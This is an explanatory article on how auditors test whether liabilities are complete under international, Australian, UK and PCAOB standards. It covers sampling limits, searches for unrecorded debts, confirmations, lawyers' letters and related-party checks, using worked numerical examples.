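AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 330* (2021), the Australian edition of ISA 330, requires auditors to perform substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, even when they assess the risk as low. In substantive procedures, auditors look for misstatements directly, for example by examining documents or comparing figures, whereas in tests of controls they examine the company's own checks. AUASB explains that the requirement exists because risk assessment is a matter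 of judgement and may not identify every risk, and because managers can override controls.

The PCAOB's *AS 2301* sets a different minimum, requiring the auditor to perform substantive procedures for each relevant assertion of each significant account and disclosure, however good the controls appear.

This difference affects whether auditors must test for omissions. Under ISA 330, auditors must do some direct testing of a material account even if they have found no risk there, but they do not have to test every assertion. They could check recorded payables against invoices, which would not reveal unrecorded payables. Under AS 2301, auditors must test the completeness of payables directly once they have identified completeness as a relevant assertion for that account. If they have not identified it as relevant, this minimum requirement does not cover completeness.

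| | International standards | PCAOB standards |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | Inherent risk is close to the upper end of the spectrum | The risk needs special audit consideration |
| Minimum direct testing | Some for every material account or disclosure | Every relevant assertion of every significant account or disclosure |
| Tests of individual items for a significant risk | Required if the auditor does not also test controls | Always required |
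| Material items with no identified risk | The auditor must reconsider them | No separate check |

Direct testing alone is sometimes not enough, as with the cash that a charity collects. The AUASB gives the example of a telephone company, whose calls leave no evidence that an auditor can observe outside the company's systems. To check whether the company has recorded all its revenue, the auditor normally has to test the controls that capture the calls and pass them to the billing system.

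### Motives for hiding debts

Auditors also have to consider whether managers might leave something out on purpose. The PCAOB tells them to look for an incentive or pressure to commit fraud, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify it to themselves. Auditors can conclude that a fraud risk exists even if only one of these is present.

Loan terms are a common source of pressure, and the PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, lists difficulty in meeting them as an example. Suppose a bank can demand repayment if a company's total debts exceed €20 million. The books show €14 million, but the finance director has hidden the €8 million loan that a director's relative made to the company. Recording it would raise the total to €22 million and breach the bank's terms. An auditor who reads those terms will see why somebody might want to keep new borrowing off the books.

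The audit team must brainstorm how managers could commit and conceal fraud, including by omitting disclosures. During this discussion, members must set aside any belief that management is honest. They must also ask managers, the audit committee, internal auditors and other employees what they know about fraud. When auditors weigh the answers, they must consider that managers are often in the best position to commit fraud.

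Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, and must always consider the risk that managers will override controls. There is no similar presumption about understated liabilities, so the auditor has to recognise that risk in the particular company.

Audit procedures that address management override can also help auditors find some hidden debts. The PCAOB requires auditors to examine journal entries, review estimates for bias, and evaluate the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. Reviewing estimates might reveal that the building firm's managers have been too optimistic about the bakery's lawsuit. Examining journal entries is less useful when nobody has recorded the debt. But if the €8 million reached the company's bank account, somebody had to account for the cash, and an auditor might find an entry that disguises the loan as sales.

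The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has revised ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud. According to its fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year matches the calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts. The British regulator's edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, has the same effective date.

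Under the revised standard, auditors must find out about the company's whistleblower programme, through which employees might report a hidden debt. They must also apply a "fraud lens" when they identify risks, and make their tests less predictable. Before finishing the audit, they must reconsider whether their fraud risk assessments are appropriate and whether they have enough evidence. The IAASB also says that the inherent limits of an audit do not justify accepting unpersuasive evidence.

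### Who chooses the tests

Throughout this process, the auditor decides what to test. The standards require the auditor to design the procedures, and management does not approve them. Management supplies the records, answers questions, and may argue that a risk rating is too high. If managers could choose the tests, they might steer the auditor away from an omission they were hiding, or from one they had never thought to look for.

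Managers may still learn the auditor's habits. If the furniture maker's finance director knows that the auditor never looks at invoices below €50,000, the director could hide a €120,000 bill by asking the supplier to split it into three and keeping them all out of the books. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to vary their procedures from year to year. They can test accounts they normally skip, pick items below their usual size limit, visit different sites, or arrive unannounced.

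The client can still influence the work indirectly. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that companies may insist on tight deadlines or push for lower fees, and that audit firms' own budgets and staff evaluations can discourage scepticism. These pressures can distract auditors from identifying fraud risks. For example, an auditor may be free to spend two days in the warehouse but have the budget for only one morning.

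### Risks the auditor does not identify

An auditor who fails to identify a risk may do little or no testing for it. The SEC (2023) described risk assessment as the basis of the audit and warned that auditors who lack scepticism may fail to identify risks.

Suppose the furniture maker rents a small yard where it stores varnish. Some has leaked into the soil, and the landlord wants the company to pay for the clean-up. The rent is too low to attract the auditor's attention, nobody mentions the yard, and the accounts contain no provision or note about the clean-up. The auditor may examine the payables carefully, find the haulier's invoice, and still miss the clean-up costs. Checking more supplier invoices would not help. Both AUASB and the PCAOB say that extra testing is useful only if the procedure is relevant to the risk.

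The auditor might still find the problem by chance, perhaps through an unannounced visit to the yard or a lawyer's bill that mentions the landlord. It would then have to revise its risk assessment and plan more work.

Poor risk assessment can also cause an auditor to miss ordinary debts. *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* (McGowan and Grice) reports that poor risk assessment has been a major problem in American peer reviews, in which accountants check the work of other firms. Some auditors had not assessed risk for each assertion, and others had not linked their tests to the risks they had found. An auditor who rates payables as "medium risk" without assessing completeness separately may test only the debts the company has recorded.

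## Testing for liabilities missing from the books

An auditor who suspects that the furniture maker's payables are incomplete has to start from some record other than the ledger and trace items from it to the ledger. The ledger lists only the debts the company has recorded, and the haulier's invoice is not among them.

### Direction of testing

Auditors test existence by vouching, which means working back from a ledger entry to the invoice and delivery record behind it. To test completeness, they work forward from a delivery record to the ledger, which is called tracing.

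Both tests compare the same two sets of records, but they find different errors. According to AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the guidance attached to an Australian edition of ISA 330, auditors test existence by selecting from the items that make up a figure in the accounts. To test completeness, they select from items they expect the figure to include, and then investigate whether those items are included.

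Under paragraph .07 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the procedure to test for understatement or overstatement. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* applies the same idea to payables. Testing the recorded payables may be relevant if the auditor is looking for overstatement, but it "would not be relevant" to understatement.

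The PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, rules out sampling recorded items to find omitted ones, and it applies this rule to sales too. If a company has shipped goods without recording the sales, the auditor can find the missing sales by starting from the shipping documents.

### Why a sample of the ledger cannot find an omission

Auditors often choose entries by monetary unit sampling, which gives every euro in an account the same chance of selection. The auditor lists the entries with a running total and sets a sampling interval of *J* euros. The auditor then picks a random starting point within the first *J* euros, moves through the list in steps of *J* euros, and tests the entry at each point. If payables total €2 million and *J* is €50,000, the auditor makes 40 selections.

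An entry that the company has recorded at *b* euros has this chance of selection:

**P(selected) = min(1, *b* ÷ *J*)**

An entry of €10,000 covers one fifth of a €50,000 step, so the auditor has a 0.2 chance of selecting it. An entry of €50,000 or more covers at least a full step, so the auditor is certain to select it. The table applies the formula to the carpenter's and haulier's invoices, and to a steel supplier's bill that a bookkeeper recorded with a zero missing.

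| Debt | True amount | Amount in the ledger | Chance of selection | Chance if recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's invoice | €5,000 | €50,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Steel supplier's bill | €100,000 | €10,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Haulier's invoice | €60,000 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The bookkeeper's extra zero makes the carpenter's invoice ten times more likely to be selected, so the method suits auditors who are worried about inflated figures. But understating a debt makes it less likely to be selected. If the auditor had selected the steel supplier's bill, they would have easily found the missing €90,000 by looking at the invoice, but the small ledger figure makes selection unlikely. If the ledger contained ten such bills, the auditor could expect to select only two.

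A smaller interval raises the chance of selecting the steel supplier's bill, to 0.4 at €25,000 and 1 at €10,000. The haulier's invoice has a chance of 0 at every interval, because zero divided by any *J* is zero.

The AUASB's edition of the international sampling standard requires auditors to give every unit in the population a chance of selection. A sample of the ledger can meet this rule and still miss the haulier's invoice, because the invoice is not in the population.

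The usual statistics don't reveal this problem either, because they measure sampling risk, the risk that a sample differs by chance from the items it came from. The PCAOB treats the choice of an unsuitable procedure as "nonsampling risk", which remains even if the auditor tests every item. An auditor may be 95% confident that the recorded payables are not materially overstated, but that figure doesn't measure the risk that other payables were never recorded.

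The auditor can easily find the haulier's invoice by sampling bank payments instead. If the company pays the €60,000 in February, the payment will appear in that month's bank transactions, and sampling that month's payments with the same €50,000 interval is certain to select it.

### Where an omitted debt still leaves a trace

February's bank payments are an example of an independent source population. This is a set of records that was created outside the ledger or report being tested and would still show items omitted from it. The American interpretation of 1986 used the older term "related population". A footnote in the PCAOB's archive defines this as a population, other than the recorded account, that auditors would expect to contain evidence of whether the account is complete.

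Auditors search for unrecorded liabilities by checking records that may reveal debts missing from the books. ASA 500 lists payments after the year end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and unmatched receiving reports as possible sources. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a textbook chapter, adds unmatched purchase orders and letters to suppliers.

| Source | Who creates it | A debt it could reveal | A debt it would miss |
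|---|---|---|---|
| Payments after the year end | The company and its bank | A December bill that the company pays in February | A bill that is still unpaid |
| Unpaid invoices | Suppliers | The haulier's invoice, if someone opens the drawer | Timber that the sawmill has not billed yet |
| Unmatched receiving reports | Warehouse staff | Timber delivered in December and billed in January | Legal advice, which never passes through the warehouse |
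| Suppliers' statements | Suppliers | An invoice that got lost during a change of software | A debt to a supplier that sends no statements |
| Replies to the auditor's letters | Suppliers and banks | A debt to a supplier whose balance in the ledger is zero | A debt to somebody the auditor has never heard of |

Auditors can find unrecorded debts by checking payments made after the year end. Most companies pay their suppliers eventually, even if they have lost the paperwork, because suppliers complain. The auditor takes a payment and finds out when the company received the goods or services. Suppose the furniture maker pays a sawmill €45,000 on 20 January. If the timber arrived on 18 December, the company owed the money at the year end, and the auditor looks for the debt in December's payables. If the timber arrived on 8 January, the debt belongs to the new year and should not be in December's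 payables. The invoice date can mislead, because the sawmill may bill in January for timber it delivered in December.

The auditor should look beyond the company's own record of what it paid. ISCA (2013), Singapore's accountancy body, advised auditors of companies with poor records to check the bank statements as well as the payment vouchers (internal forms that authorise payments), because the statements also show electronic payments.

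Warehouse staff fill in a receiving report when goods arrive, and accounts staff normally match it with the purchase order and the supplier's invoice before recording the debt. A receiving report with no invoice attached may therefore mean that the company has the goods but hasn't recorded what it owes for them. An unmatched purchase order is weaker evidence of an unrecorded debt, because a company usually owes nothing for goods it has ordered until the supplier delivers them.

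ASA 500 warns that some electronic records cannot be retrieved after a certain time, so auditors may have to ask the company to keep them. The furniture maker, for example, replaced its purchasing software in November. If it deletes the old system in January, the auditor may lose access to the delivery records for most of the year.

**Suppliers' statements.** Many suppliers send customers a monthly list of invoices, payments and the balance due. CPA Ireland teaches students to tick off the items that appear in both the statement and the customer's ledger, then examine the rest. Suppose a varnish supplier's statement shows that the furniture maker owes €85,000, while the furniture maker's ledger shows €40,000. Of the €45,000 difference, €15,000 is a payment that the furniture maker made on 30 December and the supplier received in January, so it is not an omission. The other €30,000 is an invoice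 that the furniture maker left out of its ledger.

ISCA also suggests looking at supplier statements from after the year end, because a supplier that was slow to bill for December's deliveries may not list them until January or February.

**Letters to suppliers and banks.** Auditors can also write to a supplier and ask what the company owes, a procedure called confirmation. To check that recorded debts are real, an auditor would naturally write to the suppliers with the largest balances. McGraw Hill suggests including suppliers with small or zero balances when looking for omitted debts. If the furniture maker bought €300,000 of timber from a sawmill during the year and its ledger shows that it owes the sawmill nothing, the zero may be correct, or December's invoices may be missing.

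Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), confirmation can provide evidence that payables and debt are complete. The auditor chooses whom to ask, and sends the request and receives the reply directly, so managers have less opportunity to change the reply. The auditor can state the balance and ask whether the supplier agrees, or leave it blank for the supplier to fill in. A blank form may produce more reliable evidence, because the supplier cannot approve a figure that is too low without checking it. It also takes more effort to answer, so fewer suppliers may reply.

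Auditors can also ask suppliers to reply only if they disagree. This gives much less evidence because silence may mean that the supplier agrees or that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient on their own. Auditors must also consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead them. A sawmill that is owed money will normally want to say so, but a director's relative may have agreed to keep a loan secret.

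When auditors confirm a company's cash with its bank, the PCAOB tells them to consider asking about loans and credit lines too. If they ask only about cash, the bank might answer accurately without mentioning a €5 million loan it made to the company.

In a cutoff test, the auditor examines transactions just before and after the year end to see whether the company recorded them in the right year. At the furniture maker, the auditor could take the last 20 receiving reports of December and check that the debt for each delivery is in December's ledger. The auditor could also check whether any of the first purchases in January's ledger were for goods that arrived in December.

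*Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a fraud scenario set in a US Department of Defense agency, shows how these tests work alongside interviews. The auditors try to trace payables to the agency's detailed ledger and notice that some invoices are missing. Managers at first give no explanation, but employees say they were told to leave the transactions out. The auditors then compare invoices, receiving documents and payments, and find that 85 of 120 transactions are unrecorded. When the auditors return with this evidence, managers admit what happened. The scenario gives no amounts, and because it is a teaching case, the 85 out of 120 is not an estimate of how common such omissions are.

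### How independent the source needs to be

An auditor can use almost any separate record to find an overlooked debt. The person who put the haulier's invoice in a drawer had no control over the warehouse log and no reason to alter it.

When someone deliberately hides a debt, the auditor needs evidence that person can't easily alter. A finance director who hides a bill may also be able to remove the receiving report, so a warehouse file that would reveal an honest mistake could be useless. The director would find it much harder to change the supplier's or the bank's records.

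Software can also make two records less independent than they look. Suppose the furniture maker's new system creates both the receiving report and the ledger entry from a single scan of the delivery note. If a worker forgets to scan it, both records will lack the delivery, so comparing them will not show the auditor that the ledger is incomplete. A paper log kept by the security guard at the gate might be a better source, even though it is less tidy.

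### A worked search

Suppose a washing-machine manufacturer closes its books on 31 December. Its auditor sets materiality for the accounts as a whole at €1 million and performance materiality, a lower amount used to plan and evaluate tests, at €750,000. The gap makes it less likely that misstatements that are individually small, or that the auditor never finds, will add up to a material total. The PCAOB calls the corresponding limit on a single account "tolerable misstatement".

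The company pays out €8.0 million in January and February. The auditor tests every payment over €100,000, which covers €6.4 million. For each one, the auditor obtains the invoice and the delivery record, works out whether the company owed the money on 31 December, and looks for the debt in December's ledger. Payments worth €430,000 were for debts the company owed on 31 December but had not recorded.

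The auditor cannot assume that the remaining payments, which total €1.6 million, contain the same share of unrecorded debts as the large ones. AS 1105 does not allow auditors to project results from items they selected for a characteristic such as size. The shares could differ because the accounts department checked large bills more carefully than small ones, or because someone hid only the large ones.

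The auditor cannot ignore the small payments either, since €1.6 million is more than twice performance materiality. For American audits, PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explicitly requires an auditor who tests specific items to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of material misstatement in the remaining items and, if there is, to test for it.

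The auditor therefore draws a representative sample of the small payments, worth €200,000 in total, and finds €15,000 of unrecorded December debts. That is 7.5% of the sample. Projecting it to the whole group gives:

**€15,000 ÷ €200,000 × €1,600,000 = €120,000**

| Payments | Total | Amount tested | Unrecorded debts found | Estimated unrecorded debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over €100,000 | €6,400,000 | €6,400,000 | €430,000 | €430,000 |
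| €100,000 or less | €1,600,000 | €200,000 | €15,000 | €120,000 |
| All | €8,000,000 | €6,600,000 | €445,000 | €550,000 |

The estimate of €550,000 is below the €750,000 limit, but it does not yet allow for sampling error. The large payments add no sampling error, because the auditor tested them all. The €120,000 estimated from the sample could easily be too low, because the sample may have contained disproportionately few unrecorded debts.

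The total would reach €750,000 if unrecorded debts made up €320,000 of the small payments, or 20% of them. So the auditor needs to know how likely a sample is to show 7.5% when the true figure is 20%. This depends on how many payments are in the sample:

- If the sample contains 40 payments of €5,000, three of them for unrecorded debts, the chance of finding so few would be between 2% and 3%.
- If it contains 13 payments of about €15,000, one of them for an unrecorded debt, the chance would be more than one in five.

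These figures assume random selection, payments of equal size, and debts that the company either recorded in full or omitted entirely. Both samples cover about the same amount of money, but the auditor can draw a much firmer conclusion from 40 payments than from 13.

AS 2315 does not require this calculation, and auditors can use judgement instead. In the standard's example, a projected misstatement of $10,000 is comfortably below a limit of $50,000. The standard also warns that the risk may be unacceptably high when the projection is close to the limit. The washing-machine company's €550,000 is 73% of its limit, which is nearer to that situation than to the $10,000 example.

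The auditor would normally ask the company to record the €445,000 of debts found so far. If it does, the estimate of what is still missing falls to €105,000, which is 7.5% of the €1.4 million of untested payments. Unrecorded debts would then have to make up more than half of those payments to reach €750,000. The correction lowers the remaining risk far more than a slightly larger sample would.

Even so, the auditor needs to know why the debts were missing. If several bills came from one factory whose manager was on leave in December, the auditor might test all of that factory's payments. If someone held the bills back to improve the year's profit, the auditor would have to reconsider the whole audit, including what that person said about other accounts. In either case, the auditor must add any remaining errors to those in other accounts before deciding whether the financial statements are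 materially misstated.

Under AS 2315, the auditor can leave a payment with no paperwork unexamined only if treating it as a misstatement would not change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor has to look for other evidence. The reason the documents are missing also matters, because a finance director who cannot produce the invoice for a €90,000 payment may have lost it or may be withholding it.

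### What this search misses

The €550,000 covers only debts that the company paid in January or February. Suppose a roofing firm finished repairing the company's factory in November and billed it €900,000. The company complained about leaks, never recorded the bill, and paid it in May, two months after the auditor signed the audit report. The payment is not among the €8.0 million, so neither the tests of large items nor the projection could include this debt, which alone exceeds performance materiality.

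Extending the search into March would not help. McGraw Hill recommends looking at purchases and payments for "a limited time after year end", and any auditor has to stop before giving an opinion. This is partly why auditors also check the other sources. The auditor might find the invoice in a file of disputed bills, or write to the roofing firm after noticing scaffolding on a factory visit.

A debt that the company pays from an undisclosed account is harder to find. Suppose the company has a hidden €8 million loan from a director's relative and pays the interest from an account at a bank the auditor doesn't know it uses. The payments do not appear in the company's records or in statements from its known banks. The lender does not send the accounts department a bill, and no goods arrive at the warehouse. The auditor could test every payment on the list without finding the loan.

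The chance of finding a debt in any one source can be written as a product:

**P(found) = P(in the source) × P(selected) × P(recognised)**

The second term is the chance that the auditor selects the debt if it is in the source, and the third is the chance that the auditor then recognises it as unrecorded. Suppose an ordinary small bill has a 90% chance of being paid by the end of February. The auditor samples one small payment in eight and would recognise an unrecorded debt 95% of the time. The chance of finding that bill is 0.90 × 0.125 × 0.95, or about 11%. If the auditor tested every small payment, the chance would rise to 0.90 × 1 × 0.95, or about 86%.

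For the hidden loan, the first term is zero, so the answer is zero however many payments the auditor tests. A larger sample raises only the second term. The auditor has to look in a different source to raise the first term and examine each item more carefully to raise the third. A forged delivery note, for example, could make a December debt look like a January one even if the auditor selects the payment.

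Using several sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. A February payment and a supplier's statement could each reveal the haulier's invoice, but neither would reveal the loan. This kind of search can also miss lawsuits and guarantees, because there may be no bill to find.

### Testing the company's own lists

In the worked search, the auditor started from €8.0 million of payments. If the finance director supplied the list of payments and left out one of €200,000, the auditor could not select it. Like a sample of the ledger, the search would then miss anything left out of the record it was drawn from.

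This is why paragraph .10 of AS 1105 requires auditors to test the company's lists, or the controls over those lists, before relying on them. Auditors must also evaluate whether a list is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. For instance, a list of monthly payment totals would be too coarse for an auditor who needs to examine individual bills.

One way to test the list is to compare it with bank statements. The auditor can also check the total, because the money that left an account must equal the opening balance plus receipts, minus the closing balance. Suppose the washing-machine company's bank confirms that the company had €3.1 million on 31 December, received €7.4 million over the next two months, and had €2.3 million at the end of February:

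**€3.1m + €7.4m − €2.3m = €8.2m**

If the list comes to €8.0 million, it lacks €200,000 of payments, unless there is some innocent explanation such as a difference in dates.

Receiving reports need a different check. If the warehouse uses numbered forms, and December's run from 4,101 to 4,388, there should be 288 of them. An auditor who receives only 285 can ask for the other three. Staff may have spoiled those forms and thrown them away, or the forms may record deliveries that someone wants to hide.

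McGraw Hill's *Tests of Details of Classes of Transactions, Account Balances and Disclosures* has auditors add up the list of payables and compare the total with the general ledger, the company's main set of accounts. In the textbook's example, a clothing company's list comes to €62,509,740. If the totals differ, the list may be incomplete, but they would still agree if a debt were missing from both the list and the ledger.

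Auditors can test one list against another, but the second may be incomplete too, and so may any list used to check it. In practice, they try to find a record that the company does not control, such as a bank's. A bank can confirm only what passed through the accounts it holds, so auditors still need to know which banks to ask.

A statement that the bank sends directly to the auditor is better evidence than a file that the finance director has downloaded and emailed. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over its handling.

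The PCAOB softened this requirement before it took effect. *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets an auditor skip the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. This saves work on low-risk records, but a well-forged bank statement might raise no suspicion, so the concession relies on the auditor judging the risk sceptically.

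### Testing every item with software

Auditors once sampled invoices because they did not have time to read them all. If the records are electronic, software can now compare every purchase order, receiving report, invoice and payment, and list any that do not match. According to the PCAOB's 2024 release, auditors used such tools mainly to identify risks, but some had begun using them to test all the items in an account. PCAOB staff saw the tools used mostly in work on revenue, receivables, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments, and did not list payables among these areas.

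At the washing-machine company, software could compare all €1.6 million of small payments with the December ledger. The auditor would no longer have to extrapolate from €15,000 to €120,000 or worry about whether the sample contained 13 payments or 40. The comparison would also find small unrecorded debts that a sample would probably have missed.

The PCAOB notes that software used to match every item may flag dozens or even hundreds of them. The auditor has to investigate whether the flagged items indicate misstatements or weak controls, and may be able to deal with similar items as a group. If 150 of the flagged payments are delivery charges that suppliers bill separately, the auditor could perhaps test that explanation once for all of them. If the flagged items have nothing in common, grouping them may be inappropriate.

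Software that checks every entry in the ledger cannot find a missing one. To test completeness, it must start from another source, such as the bank's list of payments, and it can match only the data the auditor has. Suppose a factory manager tells staff not to file receiving reports for the last week of December and holds back the invoices for that week's deliveries. The reports and the ledger would both lack those deliveries, so the software would find no mismatches.

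During the PCAOB's consultation, some commenters asked whether an auditor needs to do anything more when software has matched a whole population and found no exceptions. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. In its example, an auditor who uses the company's own data to match the quantities it invoiced with the quantities it shipped may still need to examine a sample of records from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments. The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group had also raised the concern that these tools could lead auditors to rely too heavily on information the company produces.

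The IAASB is also revising its international standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly to accommodate new technology. It published draft changes in August (IAASB, 2026), is accepting comments until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*), and is aiming for final versions in late 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026).

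## Obligations that leave no invoice

A search of payments and supplier records can miss obligations that nobody bills for, such as lawsuits, guarantees, private promises to customers, loans from a director's relative and the cleanup of polluted soil under a rented yard. To find them, auditors read the company's papers and question people who might know about them, including the company's lawyers and banks.

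### Minutes, contracts and official letters

The PCAOB's *AS 2505* lists board minutes, loan agreements, leases and letters from government agencies among the documents in which auditors may come across legal claims. The building firm's directors would probably discuss a €2 million lawsuit, so the minutes should mention it. But minutes don't help with a matter that nobody raised with the board, and an entry such as "the directors discussed legal matters" gives the auditor very little information.

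Leases and official letters are good places to look for environmental clean-up costs. The furniture maker's lease on its varnish yard may require it to return the land clean, or an inspector may have written to complain about the leak. Either document would prompt the auditor to ask about the soil, though estimating the cost might take a specialist. There may be no letter if nobody has noticed the leak.

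Side agreements are harder to find because the contract can mislead. Suppose the furniture maker sells a retailer €700,000 of benches in December, and its sales director promises by phone to take back any unsold by August. The signed contract shows an ordinary sale. The PCAOB says an auditor who has reason to suspect a side agreement in a high-risk transaction that is complex or unusual should consider asking the other party to confirm the terms. Without that suspicion, the auditor may never ask. If asked, the retailer might mention the phone call, unless its buyer has agreed to keep quiet.

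### Letters to the company's lawyers

Auditors are not usually qualified to judge a lawsuit, so they ask the company's lawyers. Under AS 2505, management gives the auditor a list of claims and its view of each. Management then sends the list to the law firms it consulted and asks them to send their comments to the auditor. The auditor also examines lawyers' invoices, which may reveal a firm that management did not mention. If a law firm refuses to provide the information, the PCAOB treats the refusal as a scope limitation serious enough to rule out a clean opinion.

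The international standard, ISA 501, makes the letter to a company's outside lawyers conditional. Under the British edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 501* (2022), auditors must always question management, read minutes and correspondence with the lawyers, and review legal expenses. They have to write to the lawyers only if they see a risk of material misstatement in a known claim, or signs that another material claim may exist. An auditor could ask the lawyers to report every claim they know of, but the Law Society has told English solicitors that it cannot recommend answering such general requests. The auditor can instead send management's list of claims and ask the lawyers whether it is incomplete.

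American lawyers follow a policy that the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted in 1975 and that PCAOB's *AU Section 337C* reprints. Whether they mention a matter that management left off the list depends on the kind of matter.

| What management left off the list | Example | Would the lawyers normally tell the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit that somebody has filed or openly threatened | The bakery's claim over the scaffold | Yes, if they have worked on it and it is material |
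| An obligation under a contract | A guarantee of another company's loan | No |
| An unasserted claim, which somebody could bring but has not | A possible injury claim over a faulty product | No |

Even when lawyers discuss a case, they often give no opinion on who will win. Under the ABA policy, they call a loss "probable" only if it is "extremely doubtful that the client will prevail", and "remote" only if the client's chance of losing is slight. The ABA expected most cases to be neither. The building firm's lawyers would probably give no opinion at either a 60% or a 30% chance of losing. Under IFRS, the firm must record €2 million at 60% but only write a note at 30%, so the letter may not help the auditor with the most important judgement, which is whether the firm must record the loss.

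### Unasserted claims

Suppose an engineer at the furniture maker discovers in November that a bolt in its swing seats can snap. The company has sold 4,000 of the seats and asks its law firm whether injured customers could sue. No customer has complained yet.

American accounting rules let the company stay silent if it judges that a claim is not probable, as they do for a patent infringement that the owner has not noticed. Management decides that most bolts will hold and that a claim is not probable, so it leaves the swing seats off the list.

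The law firm may disagree with management's choice of which unasserted claims to list, but it will not tell the auditor. Under ABA policy, lawyers should comment on an unasserted claim only if management has identified it and asked them to. They must not imply that they agree with the list or that it includes every such claim they know of. The auditor cannot get around this with a broader question, because the ABA considers it inappropriate to ask about all possible claims on which a company has taken legal advice.

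So the auditor receives a letter that does not mention swing seats. The letter would look the same whether the bolts were sound, management had honestly misjudged the risk, or management had hidden an engineer's report predicting injuries.

The auditor has one indirect safeguard. Management states in its letter that the lawyers will tell it if they conclude that it should disclose, or consider disclosing, an unasserted claim. The lawyers confirm this to the auditor, who then knows that they would warn management, but not whether they have. If management rejects the advice in a serious case where silence would clearly break the law, the ABA says the lawyers would almost certainly have to withdraw. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider asking why a law firm has left, although firms also leave for ordinary reasons such as unpaid fees.

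The PCAOB accepts these procedures as sufficient evidence on unasserted claims and says the public interest in confidential legal advice makes this approach necessary. That is a reason not to ask lawyers to say more, but it does not make their silence more informative. An auditor who wants better evidence about the swing seats needs other sources, such as customer complaints or conversations with the engineers.

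### The 1975 agreement and attempts to change it

The arrangement dates from March 1975, when FASB issued its rules on uncertain losses and auditors needed more information about legal claims. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (Wilson, Keller and colleagues, 2020) describes how the SEC pressed lawyers and accountants to reach an understanding. The ABA approved its policy on 8 December 1975, and the AICPA adopted matching instructions for auditors, SAS 12, on 7 January 1976.

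The lawyers' main concern was attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a client keep confidential discussions with its lawyers out of court. If the furniture maker's lawyers repeated their advice to the auditor, an injured customer might argue that the company had given up this privilege, perhaps for everything it had discussed with the lawyers about the bolts. The customer might also treat the lawyers' estimate of the damages as an admission. The ABA argued that if lawyers had to answer general questions from auditors, managers would wait longer to ask for legal advice, and disclosure would get worse.

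This argument is reasonable, because a manager who avoids lawyers may never learn that the company has to disclose anything. But it leaves the auditor most dependent on management when management has the strongest motive to stay silent. *The Accountable Attorney*, a proposal to overhaul the ABA policy, describes the process as dysfunctional, with accountants assessing legal risks they are not trained to understand and lawyers giving carefully worded replies that convey nothing. It recommends that auditors no longer evaluate legal risk.

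The ABA has not changed the policy in substance. In the 1990s, more companies began stating in their letters to lawyers that they had no unasserted claims. An ABA committee responded in 1996 by advising lawyers to state expressly that they were not discussing unasserted claims that the company's letter did not identify, and the AICPA accepted this wording. Wilson and colleagues, who have all served on the ABA committee responsible for the policy, regard the policy's survival as a sign of success.

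FASB's failed attempt to expand disclosure would have changed what companies report rather than what lawyers tell auditors. FASB began the project partly because people wanted better information about environmental liabilities, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Cancels Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project*. It received 242 letters on its 2008 draft, many warning that the proposals would force companies to give up privilege. FASB dropped the project by five votes to two, and the majority favored enforcing the existing rules instead, according to WilmerHale's *FASB Drops Contingency Disclosure Project*.

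American courts have since read those rules strictly. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered whether SAIC, a government contractor, should have disclosed possible claims over a kickback scheme involving a New York City contract. The court held that once a potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, the company may have to disclose it if it is reasonably possible, even if it is not probable. Under the ABA policy, however, management asks lawyers to comment on such a claim only if it is probable or the claimant has also shown an intention to bring it. A company may therefore have to disclose a claim that its lawyers would not mention to the auditor.

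Canada has a separate agreement, which auditors and lawyers revised in 2016. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *JPS Communication Protocols*, the law firm searches its records for possible claims as well as those already made. The ABA policy asks American law firms to check with their own lawyers about lawsuits and open threats, but not to search for other potential losses.

### Banks and related parties

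A bank that holds a guarantee knows who gave it, so auditors can find guarantees by sending confirmation requests to banks. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider, depending on the risk, asking about guarantees as well as loans. They must send the request to somebody who knows the answer, because an employee who handles deposits may know nothing about guarantees. They must also check for signs that someone has intercepted the reply, such as an unfamiliar email address. Confirmations still miss guarantees held by banks that the auditor does not know to ask.

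Related party debts are difficult because the lender may be helping to hide them. Under PCAOB's *AS 2410*, auditors ask management, the audit committee and other knowledgeable employees about related parties and any dealings with them. They must then test whether management's list is complete, and reviewing how the company compiled it is not enough. The PCAOB suggests many places to look, including:

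- shareholder registers and executives' conflict-of-interest statements;
- tax correspondence and advisers' invoices;
- executives' expense claims and life insurance policies that the company has bought.

An interest-free loan or an unusual guarantee can also be a sign of an undisclosed relationship. Auditors who find such a sign must do more than ask management about it. Under ISA 550, the international equivalent, they must inspect board minutes and replies from banks and lawyers for similar signs.

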